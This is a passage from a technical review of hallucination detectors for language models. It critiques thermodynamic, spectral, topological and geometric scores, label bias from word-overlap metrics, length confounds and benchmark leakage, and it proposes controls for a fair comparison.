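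The features that raised the AUROC to 0.87 also come from neither theory. One increases uptake for answers with many names and numbers, another uses the length of the document, and the third counts words such as "definitely" and "perhaps". Such features can pick up artefacts. As described earlier, a classifier that used only the words of the answer reached 0.84 on unfiltered HaluBench.

### Eigenvalues as energy levels

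*Thermodynamic Signatures of Reasoning* (Khazem, 2026) treats the attention in each layer as a physical system. An attention map is a table of how much each token attends to every other. Khazem averages the maps of all the heads in a layer, then averages the result with its transpose so that links have no direction. Subtracting this table from a diagonal matrix of each token's total attention gives the graph Laplacian. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_k$, one per token, serve as energy levels.

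In physics, a system that exchanges heat with its surroundings is less likely to be in a state of higher energy, and the effect is stronger at lower temperatures. Khazem uses the same formulas, with $\beta$ as the inverse of temperature:

$$Z = \sum_k e^{-\beta\lambda_k}, \qquad F = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{-\beta\lambda_k}}{Z}$$

$F$ is the free energy. The detector also uses the entropy of the probabilities $p_k$ and the heat capacity, which is $\beta^2$ times the variance of the eigenvalues under those probabilities. For eigenvalues of 0, 1 and 2 with $\beta = 1$, the free energy is −0.41, the entropy 0.83 and the heat capacity 0.42.

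In physics, free energy limits how much work a system can do at a fixed temperature. Attention has no heat or surroundings, so the method borrows only the arithmetic. Khazem also chooses the temperatures instead of deriving them from the model, computing every quantity at 20 values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 100 and letting a classifier weight the results. One of Khazem's theorems shows that knowing $Z$ exactly over a whole range of $\beta$ would determine the full list of eigenvalues, so the thermodynamic quantities are ways of summarising that list.

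They also include something much simpler. When $\beta$ is small, the free energy of a text with $n$ tokens is approximately

$$F \approx -\frac{\log n}{\beta} + \bar\lambda$$

The average eigenvalue $\bar\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1 because each token's attention weights sum to one. At $\beta = 0.01$, one end of the range, the free energy is about −460 for 100 tokens and −529 for 200 whatever the attention pattern, so the detector is effectively measuring the number of tokens.

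### The spacing of eigenvalues

Khazem's other main feature, the spectral form factor, comes from random matrix theory:

$$g(t) = \frac{\left(\sum_k \cos t\hat\lambda_k\right)^2 + \left(\sum_k \sin t\hat\lambda_k\right)^2}{n^2}$$

Here $\hat\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues after rescaling to an average spacing of one. Physicists developed this theory to describe the energy levels of complicated systems such as heavy nuclei, where neighbouring levels tend not to be close together. In simpler systems, the levels are often spaced as if placed at random. The ratio of the smaller to the larger of two neighbouring gaps averages 0.536 for the complicated systems and 0.386 for randomly placed levels.

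This theory carries over better than thermodynamics because its theorems apply to matrices whatever they represent. On HaluEval, Khazem found an average ratio of 0.52 for correct answers and 0.41 for hallucinated ones across six models. But the theory does not imply that true answers should have well-spaced eigenvalues. A label-free score based on the form factor averaged 0.71, but its direction reversed on two mathematics benchmarks. Khazem suggests that valid step-by-step reasoning needs more structured attention, and says that a small amount of labelled data per task can set the score's direction.

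*Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (2026) also uses random matrix theory. It describes noise-like hidden states as healthy and outlying eigenvalues as a sign of failure. For EigenScore, the earlier determinant score, it associates noise-like eigenvalues with weaker grounding. Both statements could be true because the matrices differ, but the theory alone does not establish which pattern to expect.

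Khazem also proves a lower bound on the AUROC of the label-free score. In the experiments, the main term of this bound was between 0.06 and 0.31, so the theorem guarantees less than the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

### Does the score do worse without the physics?

Khazem trained a linear probe on the thermodynamic quantities and the form factor together. The table shows each detector's average AUROC over six models and six benchmarks, for the detectors that Khazem ran on the same data.

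| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Thermodynamic features and form factor | 0.763 |
| Four graph measures, some using hidden states | 0.739 |
| Ten largest eigenvalues per layer | 0.698 |
| Perplexity | 0.639 |
| Maximum token probability | 0.530 |

The figures for semantic entropy and INSIDE come from earlier papers that used different conditions, so they are not a fair comparison. Khazem did not test answer length or an ordinary probe on hidden states.

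The experiment removed components of the detector without substituting others. Removing free energy lowered the AUROC from 0.798 to 0.770, and removing the form factor lowered it to 0.762. The full detector's 0.798 conflicts with the 0.763 in the main results, which supposedly cover the same 36 combinations.

The raw eigenvalues are a better control, though the probe received only ten of them per layer, compared with 90 of Khazem's features. On HaluEval, using 50 eigenvalues instead of ten raised the AUROC only from 0.698 to 0.705, so the number of features probably does not explain the whole lead. But using only the largest eigenvalues leaves out the smallest ones and any direct count of tokens. A fairer control, which Khazem did not test, would use 90 evenly spaced percentiles of the eigenvalues plus the number of tokens.

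The reported transfer between models is surprisingly good. Over the six benchmarks, a probe trained on Llama-3-8B averaged 0.833 on five other models, compared with 0.763 for probes trained and tested on the same model. On MATH-500, the figures were 0.840 and 0.683. Khazem does not explain the difference, or how a probe trained on Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, could be applied to features from Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28. These results need to be replicated before they count as evidence for the theory.

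### Do hallucinations come from bottlenecks in attention?

Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues introduced LapEigvals, the detector behind Khazem's raw-eigenvalue baseline, in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025). They propose that hallucinations may arise when a bottleneck disturbs the flow of information between tokens. Small eigenvalues of the Laplacian do reveal bottlenecks in an undirected network.

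LapEigvals, however, keeps the direction of each link. Since a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, every entry above the diagonal of the matrix is zero, and the eigenvalues of such a matrix are just its diagonal entries. For token $i$ the eigenvalue is

$$\lambda_i = (\text{average attention } i \text{ receives}) - (\text{attention } i \text{ pays to itself})$$

Binkowski and colleagues welcome this because it makes the eigenvalues quick to compute, but it also means that the eigenvalues do not determine which tokens are connected. If token 7 attends to token 1 and token 8 attends equally strongly to token 2, swapping their targets leaves every eigenvalue unchanged. The mathematics of bottlenecks therefore does not apply to these features, although they may still be useful.

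With Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe on the largest eigenvalues had AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.89 on six question-answering datasets. On TriviaQA, the eigenvalue probe scored 0.889 and a probe that used only the attention each token pays to itself scored 0.843, so the attention received adds information. An eigenvalue probe trained on TriviaQA scored 0.818 on NQ-Open, close to the 0.827 for one trained on NQ-Open, but only 0.522 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.829 for one trained on TruthfulQA. The comparison did not include length or hidden-state probes.

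Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026), in *Self-Attention as Transport*, tested the bottleneck idea with better controls. They used conductance, which for a group of tokens $S$ is

$$\phi(S) = \frac{\text{weight of the links leaving } S}{\text{total link weight of } S \text{ or of the rest, whichever is smaller}}$$

The network's conductance is the lowest value for any group. A low value means some group is nearly cut off from the rest, and a high value means attention is spread widely.

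Answer length was a serious confounder. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval and 0.74 on the medical benchmark MedHallu. *The Illusion of Progress* also found that hallucinated answers in HaluEval tend to be longer. When Dahlem and colleagues compared answers of similar length, AUROCs fell by up to 0.28. The better measures of attention still scored between 0.62 and 0.84, with the sign chosen using labels. On TruthfulQA, all the methods were close to chance.

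Hallucinated answers tended to have low conductance on HaluEval but high conductance on MedHallu. Dahlem and colleagues interpret these as two kinds of failure, attention that is too concentrated and attention that is too diffuse. This interpretation is coherent, but a user with a new, unlabeled dataset would not know which kind to look for.

Their most useful control compared each attention network with randomised versions in which every token received the same amount of attention as before. Relative to these versions, conductance had an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.57, so most of its signal came from which tokens received attention. The second singular value, another measure of bottlenecks, still had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.80. This is good evidence that the shape of the network contains some information that attention totals do not, at least in the small models they tested this way.

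### Counting loops across layers

Topology offers another way to describe a network's shape. Persistent homology tracks features such as loops as a network grows, and usually treats long-lived features as structure and short-lived ones as noise. *HalluZig* (Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey, 2026) uses zigzag persistence, a version that also lets links disappear, as they do from one layer of a model to the next.

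HalluZig keeps the strongest 10% of attention links in each layer and records the layers at which each loop appears and disappears. The number of independent loops in a network is

$$\text{loops} = \text{links} - \text{tokens} + \text{separate pieces}$$

so four tokens joined in one piece by five links have two loops. HalluZig turns the list of lifetimes into an image or a shorter summary and gives it to a random forest.

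Samaga and colleagues count loops exactly, but their interpretation of them is doubtful. They suggest that factual answers have stable loops and that hallucinations have many short-lived ones, which indicate "spurious thought loops". But tokens cannot attend to later ones, so no information travels round a loop. If token 3 attends to tokens 1 and 2, and token 2 attends to token 1, the links form a loop without any circular reasoning. The main experiments also discard loops that last fewer than five layers, which removes the short-lived loops that are supposed to indicate hallucination.

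The number of loops also depends heavily on the length of the text. If 10% of all pairs of tokens are linked, a text of 100 tokens has at least 396 loops and a text of 200 tokens has at least 1,791. Samaga and colleagues did not compare HalluZig with answer length.

On a set of annotated passages, HalluZig had an AUROC of 0.82 with Llama-2-7B, compared with 0.72 for a simple attention score. But 0.82 was the best of several runs, which averaged 0.79. HalluZig also used training labels, unlike the attention score. LapEigvals is a fairer baseline because it is trained too. With Llama-3.1-8B, HalluZig averaged 0.68 on NQ-Open, where LapEigvals scored 0.75, and 0.66 on TruthfulQA, where LapEigvals scored 0.59. LapEigvals' 0.59 is far below the 0.829 that Binkowski and colleagues reported for the same model, probably because the sampling temperature and the balance of labels differed.

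As one control, Samaga and colleagues tested a version of HalluZig that analysed the loops in each layer separately. The full method's F1 score, which combines precision and the share of hallucinations caught, was about 13% higher. This suggests that changes between layers matter, but it does not show that loops do, because counting how many links survive from one layer to the next might work equally well.

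### What do geometric scores respond to?

In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) tested three scores on answers that they varied in controlled ways. Two of the scores use the matrix $G$ of similarities between the hidden states of an answer's $m$ tokens. The hidden score is $\frac{1}{m}\log\det G$, which measures the volume that the hidden states span. Matrix entropy is $-\sum_i q_i \log q_i$, where $q_i$ is the $i$-th eigenvalue of $G$ divided by the sum of all its eigenvalues. The attention score is the average logarithm of the attention that tokens pay to themselves.

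The dataset had 400 multiplication problems, 70 questions about the years of historical events and 80 questions about how often a word appears in a list. Every answer followed the same template, and the researchers created wrong answers by changing the number. They then ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the finished text. The table gives AUROCs for the largest errors in each domain and in a balanced mixture, then for the smallest errors in the mixture before and after a correction.

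| Score | Maths | History | Counting | Mixture | Mixture, small errors | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden score | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Matrix entropy | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Attention score | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.89 |

The scores do badly on the mixture because they differ more between domains than between right and wrong answers. These figures also overstate performance, since Yeats and colleagues report each result from the best of the model's 32 layers.

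The scores also respond to different faults. When an answer repeated itself with inconsistent numbers, matrix entropy detected the fault perfectly on the mixture, but hidden score had an AUROC of 0.03, meaning it ranked nearly all the faulty answers below the correct ones. When an answer stopped early, hidden score had an AUROC of 0.83 and matrix entropy 0.39. Both changes alter the length of the answer, so the scores may be responding to length rather than to incoherence or incompleteness.

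The correction changes the number in the answer by ±1, ±2 and ±5 and scores the six altered answers. It then subtracts the average of those six scores from the original answer's score and divides the result by their standard deviation. A correct answer should score lower than the altered ones. The question and wording stay the same, so differences between domains largely cancel out.

This clever control requires plausible alternatives to the answer, which are easier to generate for numbers than for explanations. In the counting questions, the smallest errors were off by one, so the alternatives to a wrong answer always included the right one. The correction may also produce most of the gain without the geometry. One could compare average token probability across the same seven answers, and a model that can multiply 46 by 53 should give 2,438 a higher probability than the alternatives. Yeats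 and colleagues did not test this, so the gain does not yet show that geometry is needed.

### The case for analogy

A feature can be useful even if the theory that suggested it is false. Simulated annealing, a widely used method for searching possible solutions, imitates the slow cooling of metal, although the problems it solves involve no heat. Few people would have thought to record how long loops last across a model's layers without topology, or to look at the gaps between eigenvalues without random matrix theory. Khazem reports a large difference in these gaps between correct and hallucinated answers on HaluEval. If these features work on new data, users can benefit from them even if nobody can explain why they work.

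This is a reason to try a feature and keep it if it works, but not a reason to expect it to transfer.

### What would show that an analogy explains the result?

In thermodynamics, heat capacity is related to entropy by $C = -\beta\, dS/d\beta$. With Khazem's definitions, this equation holds for any list of numbers, so confirming it for attention would reveal nothing about language models.

A better test would use a prediction that follows from the analogy but not from its simpler rivals. If hallucinations occur because the model ignores a document, uptake should detect answers that rely on what the model learned in training, but should fail when the model misreads the document. Entailment probability should detect both kinds of error. Researchers could label the two kinds and compare how well each score detects them.

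To test the theory behind eigenvalue spacing, someone would have to predict the sign on a new kind of task before seeing the labels. Khazem's explanation of the reversal in mathematics suggests that the sign should also reverse on other step-by-step tasks, such as logic puzzles. Correct predictions on several such tasks would be much stronger evidence than another high AUROC with the sign chosen afterwards.

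To test whether loops matter, researchers could compare right and wrong answers of the same length, then rewire the attention links to change the loops while keeping the number of links per token and the duration of each link the same. If HalluZig did as well on the rewired networks, its signal would come from the number and duration of links. If it did much worse, the loops would carry information, though researchers would still need to alter the model's attention to find out whether loops help cause hallucinations.

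## Which results survive controlled comparison?

The AUROCs in a detector study depend on how its researchers decided which answers were hallucinated. Paying people to read thousands of answers is expensive, so many researchers use ROUGE-L instead, which compares the words of an answer with those of a reference answer. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. Precision $P$ is the share of the answer's words in that sequence, recall $R$ is the share of the reference's words, and the score is

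$$F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A common rule counts an answer as hallucinated if this score is below 0.3.

### What word-overlap labels get wrong

If the reference is "Paris" and the answer is "The capital of France is Paris", the recall is 1 but the precision is 1/6. The score is 0.29, so the rule labels a correct answer as hallucinated. With a one-word reference, it mislabels every correct answer of six words or more. The rule can also accept a wrong answer. If the reference is "10 March 1876", the answer "10 March 1976" scores 0.67 and counts as correct.

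*The Illusion of Progress* tested ROUGE-L against human judgement. Three people labelled 200 of Mistral-7B's answers to search queries. Only 40% of the answers that ROUGE-L marked as hallucinated were wrong by their labels, compared with 74% of those that the language model GPT-4o-mini marked. Both methods caught 96% of the answers that people labelled wrong. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so both are probably more accurate on ordinary answers. Four other automatic metrics agreed with GPT-4o-mini less than ROUGE-L did, so replacing ROUGE-L with one of them would not solve the problem.

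The choice of labels changes which detector looks best. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, averaged over three question-answering datasets. EigenScore is the determinant score from INSIDE.

| Detector | Llama, word overlap | Llama, judge | Mistral, word overlap | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
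| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |

EigenScore beats semantic entropy on both models with word-overlap labels but loses to it on both with the judge's labels. Switching to the judge's labels lowered EigenScore's score by 0.08 on one model and 0.16 on the other, much more than HalluGuard's average lead of 0.03 to 0.04 over INSIDE.

The largest fall was for perplexity on Mistral's answers to search queries, from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper's figure for this drop, 45.9%, is the difference divided by the lower score. As a share of the original score, the drop is 31%. Since guessing scores 0.5, the most informative description may be that perplexity lost three-quarters of its advantage over guessing.

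Including five worked examples in the prompt standardised the format of the models' answers, which made the word-overlap labels agree better with the judge's. EigenScore on Llama then scored 0.761 with word-overlap labels and 0.747 with the judge's.

### How a shared length bias raises AUROC

Random labelling mistakes pull a good detector's AUROC towards 0.5. Mistakes that depend on length can raise a bad detector's AUROC if its scores also depend on length.

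Suppose a model gives 100 short answers and 100 long ones, and half of each group are wrong. Ranking the answers by length then gives an AUROC of 0.50. Now suppose the labelling rule wrongly marks 30 of the 50 correct long answers as hallucinated. The labels then show 80 long and 50 short answers as hallucinated, and 20 long and 50 short as correct. This raises the AUROC for length to 0.66. A perfect detector's AUROC would fall from 1.00 to 0.88, because 30 of its correct verdicts would count as errors. If the rule had mislabelled 30 correct answers regardless of length, the AUROC for length would have stayed at 0.50.

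*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) attributes biased results in tests of uncertainty scores to spurious interactions with response length. The conditions for such interactions are common. In *The Illusion of Progress*, answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the ROUGE-L threshold, whether or not they were right. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, and semantic entropy's was 0.44 and 0.63. In another experiment, repeating sentences in Mistral's answers, which does not change whether they are true, raised AUROC on the search queries from 0.852 with no repetition to 0.964 with four repetitions.

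### Does anything beat length?

Better labels remove this artificial advantage, but length can still predict real errors. With the judge's labels and worked examples in the prompt, the average AUROCs were:

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Average length of ten samples | 0.721 | 0.713 |
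| Standard deviation of their lengths | 0.751 | 0.610 |

Semantic entropy beats the better length score by about 0.02 on each model. This comparison slightly favors length, because a different length score is better on each model and a user would not know in advance which to choose. Semantic entropy's advantage therefore survives this control, though it is small for a method that needs a second language model to compare meanings. EigenScore does worse than the better length score on both models.

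EigenScore may measure more than length, even though the two are highly correlated. If models produce longer and more varied answers when their uncertainty is high, length and EigenScore would both reflect that uncertainty. Comparing right and wrong answers of similar length, as Dahlem and colleagues did for attention networks, would show whether EigenScore adds information beyond length.

### Answers in the prompt

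Detectors can also score well because the experiment leaks the answer. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested 22 detectors on six datasets to find out how often this happens. They ran all 22 on Llama-3.3-70B and a few on 11 other models. In four of the datasets, including HaluEval, the prompt contained both a correct answer and a hallucinated one.

On HaluEval, the paper's own detector, DRIFT, had an AUROC of 0.96, while a control that uses only the text similarity between the hallucinated and reference answers had 0.98. When the model wrote its own answers to the HaluEval questions instead, DRIFT fell to 0.62. This is the most persuasive result in the paper because the detector and the source of the questions stayed the same.

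The control is harder to interpret. Its printed formula gives one similarity score for each pair of answers, which cannot distinguish the hallucinated answer from the other, so the experiment must have used a different version. The control also has access to the reference answer, which a deployed detector would not have. A classifier trained only on the words of the answers would test more clearly whether wording predicts the label.

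The table shows some of the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Detector | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| DRIFT | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| P(True) | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| INSIDE | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Average token probability | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Text-similarity control | 0.69 | – | 0.77 |

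The two probes trained on correctness labels, SAPLMA and DRIFT, did best on TruthfulQA and HaluBench. Among the other detectors, the semantic entropy probe did best on HaluBench and P(True) did best on TruthfulQA and RAGTruth, so the theory-based ones had no consistent advantage.

In a substitution test, DRIFT scored lower than a simpler version of itself. DRIFT takes hidden states from four layers, averages each over the answer's tokens, and gives a linear probe the change between every pair of layers, on the idea that these changes are informative. Hussain and Kantarcioglu gave the probe the hidden states themselves instead. Averaged over all 12 models, this version scored 0.883 on HaluBench and 0.718 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.879 and 0.669 for DRIFT. This makes sense because a linear probe can compute the changes from the hidden states itself.

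### Problems with the comparison

Hussain and Kantarcioglu present RAGTruth as an unsolved benchmark on which every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57. But in their table, a probe on how much hidden states vary across ten samples scored 0.78, and a detector called PRISM scored 0.39. If the 0.78 is right, at least one of these methods performs well above chance on RAGTruth. The test set also had only 100 of the 500 RAGTruth answers, so the margin of error for a detector near chance is about 0.12.

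The paper also describes HaluBench as free of text artefacts, with the control at about 0.50, but its table lists the control at 0.77, so the probes lead it by 0.14, not 0.41. Other tables in the paper are also inconsistent, with DRIFT's AUROC on the medical dataset MedHallu listed as 0.55 in one and 0.89 in another.

The comparison may have been unfair to the sampling-based detectors. The paper's reproducibility notes give a temperature of zero for all text generation. At that temperature, ten samples of an answer would be identical, so INSIDE would have no disagreement to measure and would score 0.50, as it did on four of the six datasets. But the main text describes the samples as random, so it is unclear which setting the experiment used.

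Several baselines were also simplified. HalluShift, for example, was reduced to a single cosine distance between two layers. Its AUROC of 0.31 on HaluBench would be 0.69 with the sign of the score reversed. SAPLMA, originally a small nonlinear network, was reduced to a linear probe, apparently with no loss in performance.

### Who wrote the answers?

Belikova and Rykov classify benchmarks by how their answers were produced. Some benchmarks contain errors that models made in ordinary use, some contain errors that researchers provoked, and others contain errors that somebody constructed. A detector that measures a model's uncertainty is designed to detect that model's own errors.

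The models that Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested on RAGTruth and HaluBench probably read answers that others had written, although the paper says they responded freely. Both benchmarks come with finished answers. RAGTruth's expert labels are for answers from six older models and were made before Llama-3.3-70B existed. For HaluBench, Hussain and Kantarcioglu report a single split of 250 hallucinated and 250 correct answers, but twelve models writing their own answers would almost certainly have produced twelve different splits.

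Whether the tested model wrote the answers being scored matters most for INSIDE and semantic entropy, which measure how much that model's own answers to a question vary. HaluEval and MedHallu contain each question twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. The model's uncertainty about the question is the same both times, so a score based on it has an AUROC of exactly 0.50, however well it detects the model's own errors. INSIDE's failure on these benchmarks is therefore no evidence of how well it would do on answers the model wrote itself. With the judge's labels in *The Illusion of Progress*, it scored well above chance.

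HaluBench also includes examples from HaluEval, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu otherwise treat as contaminated. Volodichev and colleagues found that a classifier given only the words of the answers reached 0.84 on the unfiltered benchmark. The two studies used different samples, but much of the probes' score of 0.91 could come from the wording of the answers.

DRIFT transferred poorly between datasets. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained it on each of the six datasets and tested it on the other five. The 30 results averaged 0.50, and 21 were between 0.45 and 0.55. The best was 0.73, from HaluEval to HaluBench, as one would expect if the two share examples. The worst was 0.31, from RAGTruth to HaluBench, where the signal reversed. The probes in this experiment were also weaker on their own datasets than in the main results (0.64 instead of 0.96 on HaluEval), so the loss from transfer is hard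 to measure. The paper gives no transfer results for INSIDE or the semantic entropy probe, so it cannot show whether theory-based detectors would have transferred better.

### Theory or labels?

In OpenHalDet, Li and colleagues avoided borrowed answers by having two Llama and two Qwen3 models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, write their own answers to questions from 17 datasets. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers using reference answers, and every detector received the same answers and labels. The researchers calculated AUROC separately for each dataset, so a detector could not raise its score by recognising which dataset an answer came from.

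The table groups the detectors by whether they were fitted to correctness labels and whether their scores come from a theory, whereas Li and colleagues group them by access to the model. Each number is a detector's overall AUROC averaged over the four models. SelfCheckGPT appears twice because Li and colleagues tested two versions.

| Group | Detectors | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to correctness labels | SAPLMA 0.755, MIND 0.753, PRISM 0.721, semantic entropy probe 0.682, HaloScope 0.598, ICR Probe 0.595 | 0.684 |
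| Heuristic, not fitted | P(True) 0.698, perplexity 0.682, SelfCheckGPT 0.655 and 0.652, word overlap between samples 0.645, stated confidence 0.608 | 0.657 |
| Theory-based, not fitted | Length-normalised entropy 0.665, SAR 0.656, EigenScore 0.624, semantic entropy 0.599, contrast-consistent search 0.587 | 0.626 |

Whether a detector was fitted to labels predicts its performance better than whether it has a theoretical basis. The three best detectors were all fitted to labels. Among the detectors not fitted to labels, the theory-based ones did slightly worse on average than the heuristic ones.

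Some of the assignments are debatable, but the heuristics stay ahead under either of two changes. Length-normalised entropy and SAR, which weights sampled answers by how similar they are in meaning, modify entropy for practical reasons. Counting them as heuristics lowers the theory-based average to 0.603. Counting perplexity as theory-based, because it resembles the derived score G-NLL, raises that average to 0.635 and lowers the heuristic one to 0.652.

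Training on labels does not guarantee a good detector either. ICR Probe learns from a summary of how hidden states change between layers, and HaloScope learns from labels that it partly generates itself. Both scored about 0.60. The other four fitted detectors learn directly from hidden states and correctness labels, and average 0.728. This distinction was drawn after the results were known, so it needs testing on new data.

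Theory-based scores did best in some settings. On multilingual reading questions with Llama-3.2-3B, SAR had the highest AUROC of any detector, 0.803, compared with 0.680 for SAPLMA. On mathematics with Qwen3-14B, length-normalised entropy was best at 0.825. But theory-based scores did worse overall, including in a smaller test on Llama-3.3-70B, where MIND averaged 0.80 over seven datasets, P(True) 0.74, EigenScore 0.63 and semantic entropy 0.62.

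### How much depends on the implementation?

Two experiments with MIND, which its designers originally trained without correctness labels, offer an informal test of what labels contribute. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained it on labels derived from entropy, and it scored 0.53 on TruthfulQA with Llama-3.3-70B. Li and colleagues trained it on correctness labels, and it scored 0.83 with the same model and question source. The experiments differed in other ways, including who wrote the answers, but those differences probably don't explain the whole gap, because SAPLMA, which used correctness labels in both, rose only from 0.75 to 0.81.

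The semantic entropy probe shows the same pattern, rising from 0.52 to 0.78. Li and colleagues describe it in one table as trained to predict semantic entropy, but their implementation notes show that they trained it on correctness. The version they tested was therefore an ordinary probe, despite its theoretical name.

Semantic entropy beat perplexity in one study and lost to it in another, although both studies used Llama-3.1-8B, questions from TriviaQA and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In *The Illusion of Progress*, semantic entropy scored 0.832 and perplexity 0.789 when tested without worked examples. In OpenHalDet, semantic entropy scored 0.709 and perplexity 0.910. The first study used ten samples and counted refusals as hallucinations, while the second used five and left refusals out.

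Li and colleagues also weighted each sample by its likelihood. If they did not divide the log-likelihoods by length, this could have made semantic entropy less reliable on long answers. Two samples with log-probabilities of −20 and −25 would get weights of 0.993 and 0.007. Even if the samples contradicted each other, their semantic entropy would be only 0.04, compared with 0.69 if they counted equally. That might explain why semantic entropy scored between 0.50 and 0.55 on school mathematics for all four models, while word overlap between the same samples scored between 0.66 and 0.72. The low rank of semantic entropy in OpenHalDet is therefore weak evidence against the discrete version, which counts samples without weighting them.

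OpenHalDet has other weaknesses. Li and colleagues used the test data to decide whether high or low values of each score indicate hallucination, so none of their AUROCs is below 0.5. On small datasets, this makes useless detectors look useful. One programming dataset had 33 test answers for Llama-3.2-3B, and a detector that scored them at random would have an average AUROC of about 0.59. This choice mostly helps weak detectors, so it cannot explain why the theory-based group came last. HaloScope's results for the two smaller Llama models are also identical to two decimal places on nine datasets, which suggests a copying error.

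The benchmark does not control for length or wording. It also does not test transfer, because Li and colleagues trained and tested each fitted detector on answers from the same dataset. The results therefore show that labels help a detector on data from the dataset it was trained on, which proponents of theory-based detectors already accept.

### One direction in the hidden states

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* studied how complicated fitted probes need to be, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets that supplied both factual and hallucinated answers. The mean shift is the direction described earlier, from the average hidden state of correct answers to that of hallucinated ones.

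| What the classifier used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Position along the mean shift only | 0.834 |
| The whole hidden state | 0.952 |
| The hidden state with the mean shift removed | 0.499 |

The paper concludes that a single direction dominates the signal. The first row gives this some support, but the last row is much less informative than it looks. A linear probe works mainly by finding directions in which the two groups' averages differ. Removing the mean shift made the averages equal in every remaining direction, so the result would have been close to 0.5 on any dataset.

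The other directions still matter because they help cancel noise. Suppose one number in the hidden state is the error signal plus some noise, and another is the same noise alone. The second number contains no error signal, so removing the first leaves nothing to detect, but subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly. In the experiments, using the whole hidden state reduced the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 17% to 5%.

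A linear probe with a penalty on large weights matched or beat 12 more elaborate designs, so a detector based on a theory about hidden states should have to beat this probe too. The signal was also spread across many neurons, which is hard to reconcile with a small, fixed set of hallucination neurons. A probe given 100 randomly chosen neurons scored 0.840, and when the researchers used different parts of the data to pick the 20 most useful neurons, only four were picked every time.

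Length alone scored only 0.51 to 0.61 on these datasets, so it does not explain the probe's success. Differences in wording could explain it, since the models were reading answers supplied with the datasets. The mean shifts of different datasets are also nearly at right angles, so a probe's high score on one dataset is no reason to expect it to transfer to another.

### A fair test

A fair test would use answers that the tested models wrote themselves and score every detector against the same labels. A language model with access to reference answers could supply the labels, if people checked a random sample of them. The researchers should decide in advance whether refusals count as hallucinations and whether to label phrases, claims or whole answers.

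A controlled comparison should also use a metric that detectors cannot satisfy trivially. One metric from Belikova and Rykov, for example, accepts any highlighting inside the reference, so a detector can earn a perfect score by marking a single character of each phrase, which on average covers only 3% of the hallucinated text.

All sampling-based detectors should use the same samples, drawn at a temperature that lets the answers vary. Each detector should get the same labelled answers for choosing layers, signs and weights, even if its designers say it needs none. Researchers should fix these choices before looking at the test data.

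The controls should include answer length, a classifier given only the words of the answer, and a rule based only on the task, like the one Dubanowska and colleagues used. Researchers should report AUROC separately for each task and test every detector, without further tuning, on datasets not used to build it.

Finally, each theory-based score needs to be compared with a substitute that uses the same information without the theory. For semantic entropy, the substitute could be the share of sampled answers that fall outside the largest group with the same meaning. The two scores may differ only slightly in performance, so the test has to be large. If both have AUROCs near 0.75 and the errors in the two estimates have a correlation of 0.5, an 80% chance of detecting a true AUROC difference of 0.02 requires roughly 2,300 hallucinated answers and as many correct ones.

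None of the studies described so far does all of this. The table shows how the three broadest comparisons measure up.

| Study | Models' own answers | Length control | Text-only control | Transfer | Theory-free substitute | Newest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Illusion of Progress* | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Llama 3.1 (2024) |
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu | Probably not | No | Partly | DRIFT only | DRIFT only | Mistral Small 3.2 (2025) |
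| Li and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No | No | Qwen3 (2025) |

Some narrower studies do better on individual requirements. Kossen and colleagues tested transfer and included a theory-free substitute, but their models date from 2023 and 2024. Volodichev and colleagues tested transfer and used a text-only control, although not on the model's own answers. Dahlem and colleagues controlled for length and used randomised networks as a substitute.

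The results are also weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026, because the newest model in the table came out in mid-2025 and the largest has 72 billion parameters. Tomov and colleagues found that size alone can change how well semantic entropy, a theory-based score, works.
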